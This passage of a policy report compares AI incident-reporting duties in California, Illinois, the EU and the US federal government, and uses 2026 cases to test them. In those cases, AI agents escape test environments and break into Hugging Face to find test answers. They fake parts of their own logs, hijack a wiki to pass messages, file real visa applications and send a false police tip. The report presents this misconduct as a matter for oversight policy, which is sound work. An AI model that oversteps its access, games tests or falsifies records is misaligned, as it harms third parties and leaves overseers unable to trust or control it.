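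Illinois's 72-hour deadline can bring reports much sooner than California's. If a developer discovered at noon on 1 March that a loss of control had injured someone, it would have to tell Illinois by noon on 4 March but could wait until 16 March to tell California. The shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside the law's definition, though. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois's definitions closely follow California's, so Illinois may learn sooner about much the same narrow set of incidents.

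Illinois also requires large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. The statements should give the state a list of the companies it oversees, which California's SB 53 does not provide for.

The audits are the most important difference, although their scope is narrow. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* explains that an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published framework, not what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass easily, while one that takes more precautions might fail because its framework promised more. Even so, an auditor could discover that a company had skipped an assessment it had promised, which Cal OES would be unlikely to learn from the company's own summaries.

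*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weaker one against audits like those in Illinois, because they test a company against promises it can update as the technology changes.

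### Proposed changes and the federal threat

California is reconsidering what SB 53 requires. The state had concluded that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting and mandatory independent verification.

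The agencies' proposals came out two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them:

- wider reporting of safety incidents
- independent testing throughout training, development and release
- baseline standards set by the state, rather than by each company
- power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
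- more information about AI systems that design their successors, and power to cap their development and use.

These recommendations have not changed SB 53. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Californian bills usually take effect in the January after they pass. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent or the state used another route, such as the budget.

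California has enacted two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, and the criteria for approving them are due by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Together they could help provide the auditors a mandatory system would need.

The federal government could stop these state laws from applying. Hayden (2026) recounts in *Patchwork or Consensus* that President Trump promised a national standard overriding state AI laws in December 2025, and that the White House published its proposed framework in March 2026. Two earlier attempts to override state laws had failed in Congress. Moses adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws among others. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress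 or the courts.

SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then comply by following the federal rules instead, even if they did not require it to send incident reports to the state. Companies would avoid duplicate paperwork, but California might have to rely on federal officials to tell it about an incident.

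## Did the reporting laws work when AI agents broke out of tests in 2026?

The reporting duties in California and the EU had their first serious trial in the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. California concluded that its law did not apply to the best-known case, the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that breach to the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Several other incidents became public only because outside researchers or journalists found them.

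### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the internal model was mainly responsible.

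OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. Its technical report, published on 26 August, dates the agents' first contact with outside computers to 26 May. An internal team noticed the escape at about that time, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 27 June a security tool flagged the agents' activity, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It brought a rebuilt system online the next day, but by 8 July the agents had reached the internet again.

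The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate further. On 20 July, it found evidence that its agents might be responsible and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies' findings matched. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

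Most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened. The agents first reached outside computers 44 days before the intrusion began, and OpenAI took another 11 days to link them to the victim, Hugging Face. It then told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, so a deadline for reporting harm would have changed little.

A duty to report near misses might have changed more. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the escape that OpenAI's team saw in late May, the state would have heard by mid-June, more than three weeks before the intrusion. If the 15 days had run only from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI could have reported as late as 12 July, when the intrusion was already under way. Under Illinois's 72-hour limit, it would have had to report by 30 June. But the staff who thought the alert too minor to stop the evaluation might also have thought it too minor to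 report.

The public learned of these warnings late. On 5 August, OpenAI staff described the breach at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Küsters, who analysed the breach for the think tank CEP in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, understood from the talk that an outage had revealed the agents' collaboration about two months after it began. Three weeks after the talk, OpenAI disclosed in a technical report that staff had seen warning signs in late May and again on 27 June, and acknowledged that these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". California's legislators held their hearing on the breach on 10 August, before this fuller account came out.

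### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after the company linked its agents to the breach.

Snow's phrase leaves the reason open, but the breach does not fit three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, which require actual harm. The agents injured nobody, so the breach was neither a harmful theft of model weights nor a harmful loss of control. They also did nothing close to the damage in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

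The remaining rule covers models that deceive their developer. Soon after the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined this rule in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, although the public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The law's exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena pointed out that most improvements in capability raise the risk somewhat, and that a breach with limited costs and no injuries is far less severe than a mass-casualty event.

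In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated within limits that OpenAI set, published findings that strengthened the evidence of deception. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state's conclusion therefore depends mainly on the condition about catastrophic risk.

The question is closer than Snow's answer suggests. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. These agents carried out such an attack and evaded control. The rule on deception requires only evidence that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, and Cal OES could have argued that an unsupervised attack on a real company was such evidence. But the developer makes the first judgement, and a company that has just lost control of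 its agents has an interest in deciding that the risk was small.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company must establish that a model deceived it and that catastrophic risk rose before it has to report. It may need a full investigation to find out either. They would base the duty on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. This would cover unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed. Their test is broader than the current one but vaguer, and they would let an agency refine it through rules.

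New York's and Illinois's laws would not have helped. They use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and neither takes effect until the start of 2027. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed probably would have required a report, since it covered a model's escape even if nobody was hurt. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach too. The bill's yearly audits would have started in 2026, so an auditor might have examined OpenAI's test environment before July, but there is no way to know whether that would have prevented the breach.

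Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53 as it stands.

Other American laws added little. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). If neither kind of law applies, a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

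State attorneys general used their general powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and Alabama's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of 24 August. A state can get far more information from a subpoena than from SB 53's "short and plain statement", but it can send one only after it learns of the event.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the AI Office?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Whether the AI Act required this report depends on whether the breach caused a kind of harm that the act lists, and on whether the act covers a model still in testing.

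Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The simplest argument for a duty to report is that OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

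The argument is harder to make from the act alone. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably caused none of the four harms in the act's definition, and that the Commission's guidance on including cybersecurity breaches is not binding. But the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, which some companies would call serious harm to property. The act does not define how much harm counts as serious.

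Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty for a different reason. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads Article 55(1)(c) as covering only models already on the market. OpenAI had not released the research model, and the evaluation was internal.

This reading has two weaknesses. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes a closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI could say that it never chose to test in the real world, but the usual reason for exempting closed tests is that they affect nobody outside, which stopped being true when the agents entered another company's servers.

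Küsters's reading also does not account for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market by July, a model covered by Article 55 took part in the breach, and under the Code even indirect involvement is enough. Together, these points make the case for a duty somewhat stronger than the case against. The case would be much weaker if the research model had acted alone, so OpenAI's duty may have depended on which models it happened to be testing.

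Küsters wants the Commission to explain in advance, either in the Code or in guidance, how companies should report serious incidents during testing. The analysis compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents during test flights as well as certified operations.

The AI Office has at least been able to ask further questions. In early December the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their agents' break-ins and could open formal proceedings before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

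### The other incidents of 2026

There were other victims besides Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models broke into real systems during tests, and outside researchers have traced further incidents to OpenAI's agents. In the table, a dash means the date is unknown, and a delay is shown as a range where only the month of the event is known.

| Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party or government | Publication | How it came to light |
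|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in May | OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before it spoke publicly | Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported it to the EU | 4 September, 14 to 18 weeks after the event | Outside researchers found it, and Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May | — | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | 11 September, 15 to 19 weeks after the event | Outside researchers found it |
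| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems, first in April | A review began on 23 July, 12 to 16 weeks after the first incident | — | End of July, about a week after the review began | Anthropic searched its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | — | A month after OpenAI discovered it | By 23 September | OpenAI emailed the Australian government |
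| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test | — | — | Nearly two months after the event | The Wall Street Journal asked Google for comment |

The German wiki incident shows what a definition based on harm can miss. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that they stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. But a government that wanted early warning of agents getting out of control would have wanted to know that thousands of them had ignored their instructions and taken over a stranger's website.

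It is unclear whether OpenAI told the EU about the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web took this to be a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would explain the conflict. He would not say when the report had arrived, so nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can judge whether OpenAI met the act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

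The facts of the RubyGems incident are also disputed. The researchers who found it said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which the act's wording allows. Without a formal report, officials have less information for checking OpenAI's account.

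The Australian case shows a different gap. Developers report to Cal OES under SB 53 and to the AI Office under the AI Act, but an agent may enter the systems of a government elsewhere. OpenAI waited a month before writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. It could have avoided that delay by sending a short first notice and a fuller account later, as Wei and Heim recommend for severe incidents.

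An outside laboratory was running the Gemini test. In such a case, a developer's duty to report works only if the laboratory notices the problem and promptly tells the developer.

None of the breakouts so far has clearly met the American states' definition of a critical safety incident, according to Fischer and Presta. Companies have started to set their own rules for incidents the laws may not cover. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting and disclosed further cases of what it calls misalignment.

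### Late detection and outside discovery

Developers often failed to notice these events, or noticed them without grasping their importance. The clearest example is Anthropic's review of 141,006 past cybersecurity test runs, which found six problem runs that made up the three incidents, according to the news article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Evidence of the earliest incident had apparently been in Anthropic's records since April, but Anthropic didn't go looking for it until two days after OpenAI's public statement.

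That sequence is a good argument for sharing reports among developers, because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents it had missed. If OpenAI had circulated a warning in late May about its agents' behaviour, Anthropic might have started its search almost two months earlier and might have avoided any incidents that happened after that.

Outsiders often raised incidents before the developers did. Hugging Face announced its own breach five days before OpenAI did, independent researchers exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and Google disclosed its incident after a newspaper asked about it. The table covers only incidents that became public, so it leaves out any that a developer found and kept quiet about. The share that developers discover themselves could therefore be higher than the table shows, and the total number of incidents is probably higher too.

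### GovAI's recommendations and the case against reporting everything

Most proposals for reform would move the trigger for a report to an earlier point, before anyone suffers serious harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026 from a research organisation, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
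2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

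Requiring developers to report near misses and incidents during internal use would fill the largest gaps that 2026 revealed. Together, these requirements would have covered the late May escape at OpenAI and ended the argument over whether the EU's rules apply to a model in testing. Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which knew by 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it but didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI sent a message four days later. Rules on preserving data matter more when agents can falsify their own logs. GovAI also notes that the EU, which did receive a report on the Hugging Face attack, does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

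The main objection is that an office can receive too many reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every cyber incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible, since most attacks on AI companies by ordinary hackers reveal nothing about how models behave. A small office reading hundreds of trivial reports could also miss an important one.

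The number of reports would depend on how the law defined a near miss. If developers had to report every time a model entered someone else's systems without permission, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have produced three reports, or six if the company reported each run separately, which any office could handle. If they had to report every attempt to get around a restriction, the number could be enormous. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report that found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A workable rule could require prompt reports when a model crosses a boundary that the developer meant to be secure, and periodic totals for attempts that failed.

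The other serious objection is that wider duties could discourage candour and, as Kolt and colleagues warned, rigorous testing. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger wherever a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment but the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment. They would set one and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also observe that, under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach although California law did not clearly require it to, and state attorneys general then opened investigations.

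GovAI proposes safe harbours to address this problem, but blanket protection would let a company ignore warnings for weeks and then escape penalties by reporting the damage. If the protection applied only to reports filed within a few days of the first sign of trouble, OpenAI could have qualified for it in late May but not in July.

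## What has the US federal government put in place since the revocation?

Since President Trump revoked the 2023 order, federal officials have repeatedly asked frontier developers for information without clearly requiring them to provide it. The president's executive orders on AI bind federal agencies, but companies can refuse requests for information. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, also examines models under voluntary agreements with developers.

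### A federal standard to override the states

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any that might force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Within 90 days of the list's publication, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. If Commerce took the full 90 days, the FCC's deadline was 9 June 2026.

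The order required officials to consider a standard but required nothing of companies. It cited statutes for the tasks it gave the Commerce Secretary and the Federal Trade Commission, but none giving the FCC power over AI models. On 30 November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so any steps the FCC had taken by then had not created a clear duty to do so.

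An FCC standard might not have increased what governments know overall. If it had required less than California's law and overridden that law, the reports the federal government gained would have been less useful than the ones the states lost.

### Early access to new models

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give federal officials 30 days of access to their models before release, and to give some operators of critical infrastructure limited early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft had set the government's period at 90 days.

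Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* attributes the shorter period to David Sacks, who also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Trump had cancelled a stricter version in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. The final order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause covers permission to release a model, so it would not stop the government from requiring companies to report on their models.

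Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models". It bases the decision on classified tests of hacking ability, which federal agencies had 60 days to develop, rather than on training compute. Like other capability tests, these can identify a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but they can't alert the government that a model is being trained. They might also miss a model whose main danger is helping people make biological weapons.

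The 30-day period also starts late because it is tied to the model's release. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it and invites the government in for the last month, officials first see it after five months of use. The invitation does not apply to models that are never released.

Officials would also need enough skilled staff to use the access well. The order called for more hiring through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme that had been seeking cybersecurity specialists. Washington Technology reported that the programme had hired ten people in the six months since its launch.

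### A bill to make reporting compulsory

On 25 June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. The bill would require frontier AI developers to tell the Commerce Secretary about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

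This duty would be broader than California's because it would include dangerous capabilities, which a developer might have to report before anyone was hurt. If the bill had already been law and had covered the escape that OpenAI's security tool flagged on 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report it by 4 July, five days before the company's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

But the bill would let the Commerce Department decide which models the duty covers, after consulting developers and other experts. An administration that did not want the reports could set the thresholds so high that few companies had to send any. Telling Congress would limit this risk only a little, since Commerce could pass on only what it had received. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

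### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

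A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for carrying it out. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could learn a great deal about developers, but the government would learn the same things only if the body had to share them.

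On 3 December, the task force and the companies set the first deadlines for four goals of what Semafor called a "nonbinding accord", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company should have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Minimum standards for oversight are due by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites the White House for the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

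The auditors add the most visibility, since no state law requires audits before 2028. But the companies are due to hire them a month before the minimum standards exist, so the first auditors may have little to check against except each company's own rules. None of the four goals commits the companies to report to the government. Faisal also notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

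### What "must immediately disclose" means in law

In early October, after Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models, the Super Intelligence Force announced that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents and move quickly to repair any harm. At the task force's first formal meeting a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

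The "must" appears to have no legal force. A White House task force can't create a duty for private companies by announcing one. The duty has to come from a statute, an agency rule made under a statute, or a contract. The accord is voluntary, and Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty seven weeks later. Officials could try to create one under the Defense Production Act, as the Biden administration did, but only while Congress keeps that power in force.

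Companies may still comply. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Even if the task force specifies no punishment, that warning can worry a company that sells to the government or wants its help. Such pressure is weaker when only the company knows about an incident than when officials are likely to discover it anyway.

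Michael's position could also affect what companies are willing to report. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. The Department of War doesn't regulate AI developers either, but it buys technology, and a company might hesitate to describe its failures in detail to a possible customer.

### What the new guidance counts as an incident

The day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published a much more precise account of what developers should report. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Even before the summer's breakouts, the administration's AI Action Plan had called for adding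 AI to the government's existing incident response plans. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote it in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation from May.

The central term, *control incident*, covers cases where one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

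One of Anthropic's October disclosures involved a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, according to Hoefer. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. The episode looks like a control incident, even though it did no obvious damage, because the model's task was limited to the practice form and nobody had told it to use the live site.

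OpenAI's agents first reached outside computers in late May, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. That first contact would have met the guidance's definition of an incident, but it was at most a near miss under the American state laws.

A *control near miss* is an event that does not become a control incident but creates a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose engineers find that a supposedly closed test environment had an open internet connection for a week, but the agents inside never used it. Although no agent did anything wrong, the company came close to an escape and could learn how the connection was left open.

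A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, whereas a control incident is one the AI causes. Under the federal definition, a cybersecurity incident jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or breaks security rules. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both kinds of incident. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without attacking any computer, and a person who steals a copy of a model's weights causes a cybersecurity incident without any agent misbehaving.

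The agencies also exclude actions that an attacker told the agent to take. If someone hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies count this as an attack on the agent rather than a control incident. The distinction is sensible, because better defences against attackers would not help with an agent that misbehaves without one. But a company may not know which kind of event it faces until it has investigated, which could delay its first report. The task force's broader demand also covers breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a company that wants to cooperate could report first and classify the event later.

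The definition gives companies some discretion over what counts as "significant". The guidance leaves severity scores for future work and recommends that each organisation set its own criteria in the meantime, so two developers could treat the same behaviour differently. NSA (2026) described the term more narrowly in a press release four days later, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its monitoring but affected nothing outside the company would count under the guidance but might not under the NSA's description.

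### What developers should record and share

Under the guidance, developers should take precautions well before an incident. They should give agents access only to what a task needs, limit the agents' network connections to an approved list and send that traffic through a monitored gateway. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. They should also restrict any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without supervision, and be able to stop an agent quickly.

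They should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. This could have saved time in 2026, because outsiders discovered several of the incidents first.

After an incident, the developer should preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did. Hoefer's summary mentions tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a written account afterwards. Tamper-resistant logs matter because the agents in the Hugging Face breach had faked parts of their own records. The developer should also check and strengthen its containment before letting the agents resume work, which might have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting out again in July.

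The last three practices concern informing affected parties, the government and the public about the incident. The three agencies behind the guidance offer channels through which developers can report both incidents and near misses to them. If several companies used these channels, officials could identify recurring failures and the safeguards that stop them, which they could not do from any single company's records.

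The guidance covers more agent behaviour than the laws described earlier, but it has no legal force:

| | Federal guidance | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding in California now, and in the other two from January 2027 | The act is binding, the Code voluntary |
| Does someone have to suffer harm first? | No | Yes, except for some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Yes under the act, but the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
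| Events during internal tests | Included | Included if they meet the narrow definition | Disputed |
| Near misses | Included | Not included | Only as supporting data after a serious incident |
| People steal a model's weights | Not a control incident | Reportable only if someone is injured or dies | Reportable within five days under the Code |

The guidance is narrower than the EU's requirements in one respect. If a hospital tool gives bad advice and a patient dies, the EU may require a report, but this would not be a control incident under the guidance because the tool did what its operator asked, even though it did it badly.

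California can let a federal standard replace its own incident reports if the standard is similarly strict. The new federal guidance defines incidents more broadly than California does, but it is voluntary, so the state would struggle to argue that it is as strict as California's legal deadline.

### The case for voluntary reporting

The administration's argument is mainly about competition. Executive Order 14365 says American companies can win the race with adversaries only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation", and warns that 50 different state regimes would be especially hard on start-ups. Avoiding 50 regimes is a good reason to prefer a single federal reporting duty, but it doesn't justify having no duty at all. Reporting is also a small burden for frontier AI developers, judging by the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 estimate.

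A better argument for the guidance is speed. Federal agencies published it three months after the Hugging Face breach, and they can revise it without a long rulemaking. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, shows how slow rulemaking can be. Operators will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). But CISA first has to complete a rule, which was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

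The history of the same law also gives a reason not to rely on voluntary reports. Before 2022, the government depended on companies to cooperate. According to SC Media, it moved to compulsory reporting in response to concerns after major attacks, such as those on the software supplier SolarWinds and the fuel pipeline operator Colonial Pipeline.

Voluntary reporting might also make companies more candid. Hoefer points out that a good incident report states what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which could help someone suing or prosecuting the company. A company that fears this may report only the minimum that a law requires. But a voluntary report can end up in court too, so this concern is an argument for safe harbours, which Congress could add to a compulsory system.

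### The critics' case

Fischer and Presta mainly object that companies decide how, when and what to report. A company that doesn't report an incident breaks no clear federal reporting duty, and it may face no penalty for the incident itself. They note that the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to apply when an agent acts by itself, so companies are mostly not responsible for what their agents break into.

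This weakens the incentive to report the incidents the government most needs to know about, since disclosure attracts scrutiny and staying silent carries little risk unless someone else discovers the breakout. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, so some companies will disclose awkward facts without a clear duty to do so. But the government can't tell how many others stay silent.

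A reporting duty would not prevent every delay. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Hoefer writes that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew. Better monitoring, which the guidance recommends, would have helped more than a deadline that starts at discovery. Critics can fairly reply that companies don't have to follow the guidance.

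Voluntary arrangements are also easy to end. A new president revoked the 2023 order in a day, even though it was compulsory for companies. Under the present arrangements, a company can stop cooperating, and the White House can dissolve its task force or lose interest.

### What Washington can learn now

The government has gained some kinds of information since 2023 and lost others:

| Information | Under the 2023 order | In December 2026 |
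|---|---|---|
| Planned and current training runs | Compulsory reports | No reporting duty |
| Large computing clusters | Compulsory reports of location and power | No reporting duty |
| Protection of model weights | Compulsory reports | No reporting duty, though the task force demands disclosure of breaches |
| What a model can do | Compulsory reports of the company's own red-team results | Government access for 30 days before release, if the developer agrees |
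| Incidents and near misses | No separate duty | Voluntary reports |
| Checks by outsiders | None required | Auditors the companies have agreed to hire |

When developers cooperate, officials can now learn more about how models behave. Testing a model directly is better than reading its developer's account of test results. A developer that fully follows the October guidance would also report escapes and near misses to the government, which the 2023 order did not require.

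The federal government has mainly lost advance knowledge of training runs. Under the rule proposed in 2024, a company that planned in December to start a very large training run in March would have had to report the plan by 15 January. Today it can train the model and use it internally without telling the government, which might first hear of it 30 days before release. The government has also lost the list of large clusters it could have used as a cross-check.

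## How far can a government rely on what developers tell it?

California's and the EU's reporting duties and Washington's voluntary channels all depend on what developers tell governments. A government can remain uninformed even if the developer doesn't lie. The developer may not notice an event, or may decide that the law doesn't cover it. Its report may omit something important, or officials may read the report without seeing why it matters.

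### From an event to an informed government

Four things have to go right before a government learns of an event from a developer. The developer must detect the event, judge it reportable and report it fully, and the authority must then understand the report. Nobody has measured how often each step succeeds in frontier AI, so the figures here are invented. Suppose developers detect 70% of the events a government would want to know about, judge half of those reportable and report 90% of those fully, and officials understand 80% of the full reports. The chance that the government ends up informed is:

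0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.25

The government misses three events in four, although no single step fails more than half the time.

| Step | Invented chance of success | Overall chance if this step never failed | Reforms that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the event | 0.7 | 0.36 | Better monitoring, preserved records |
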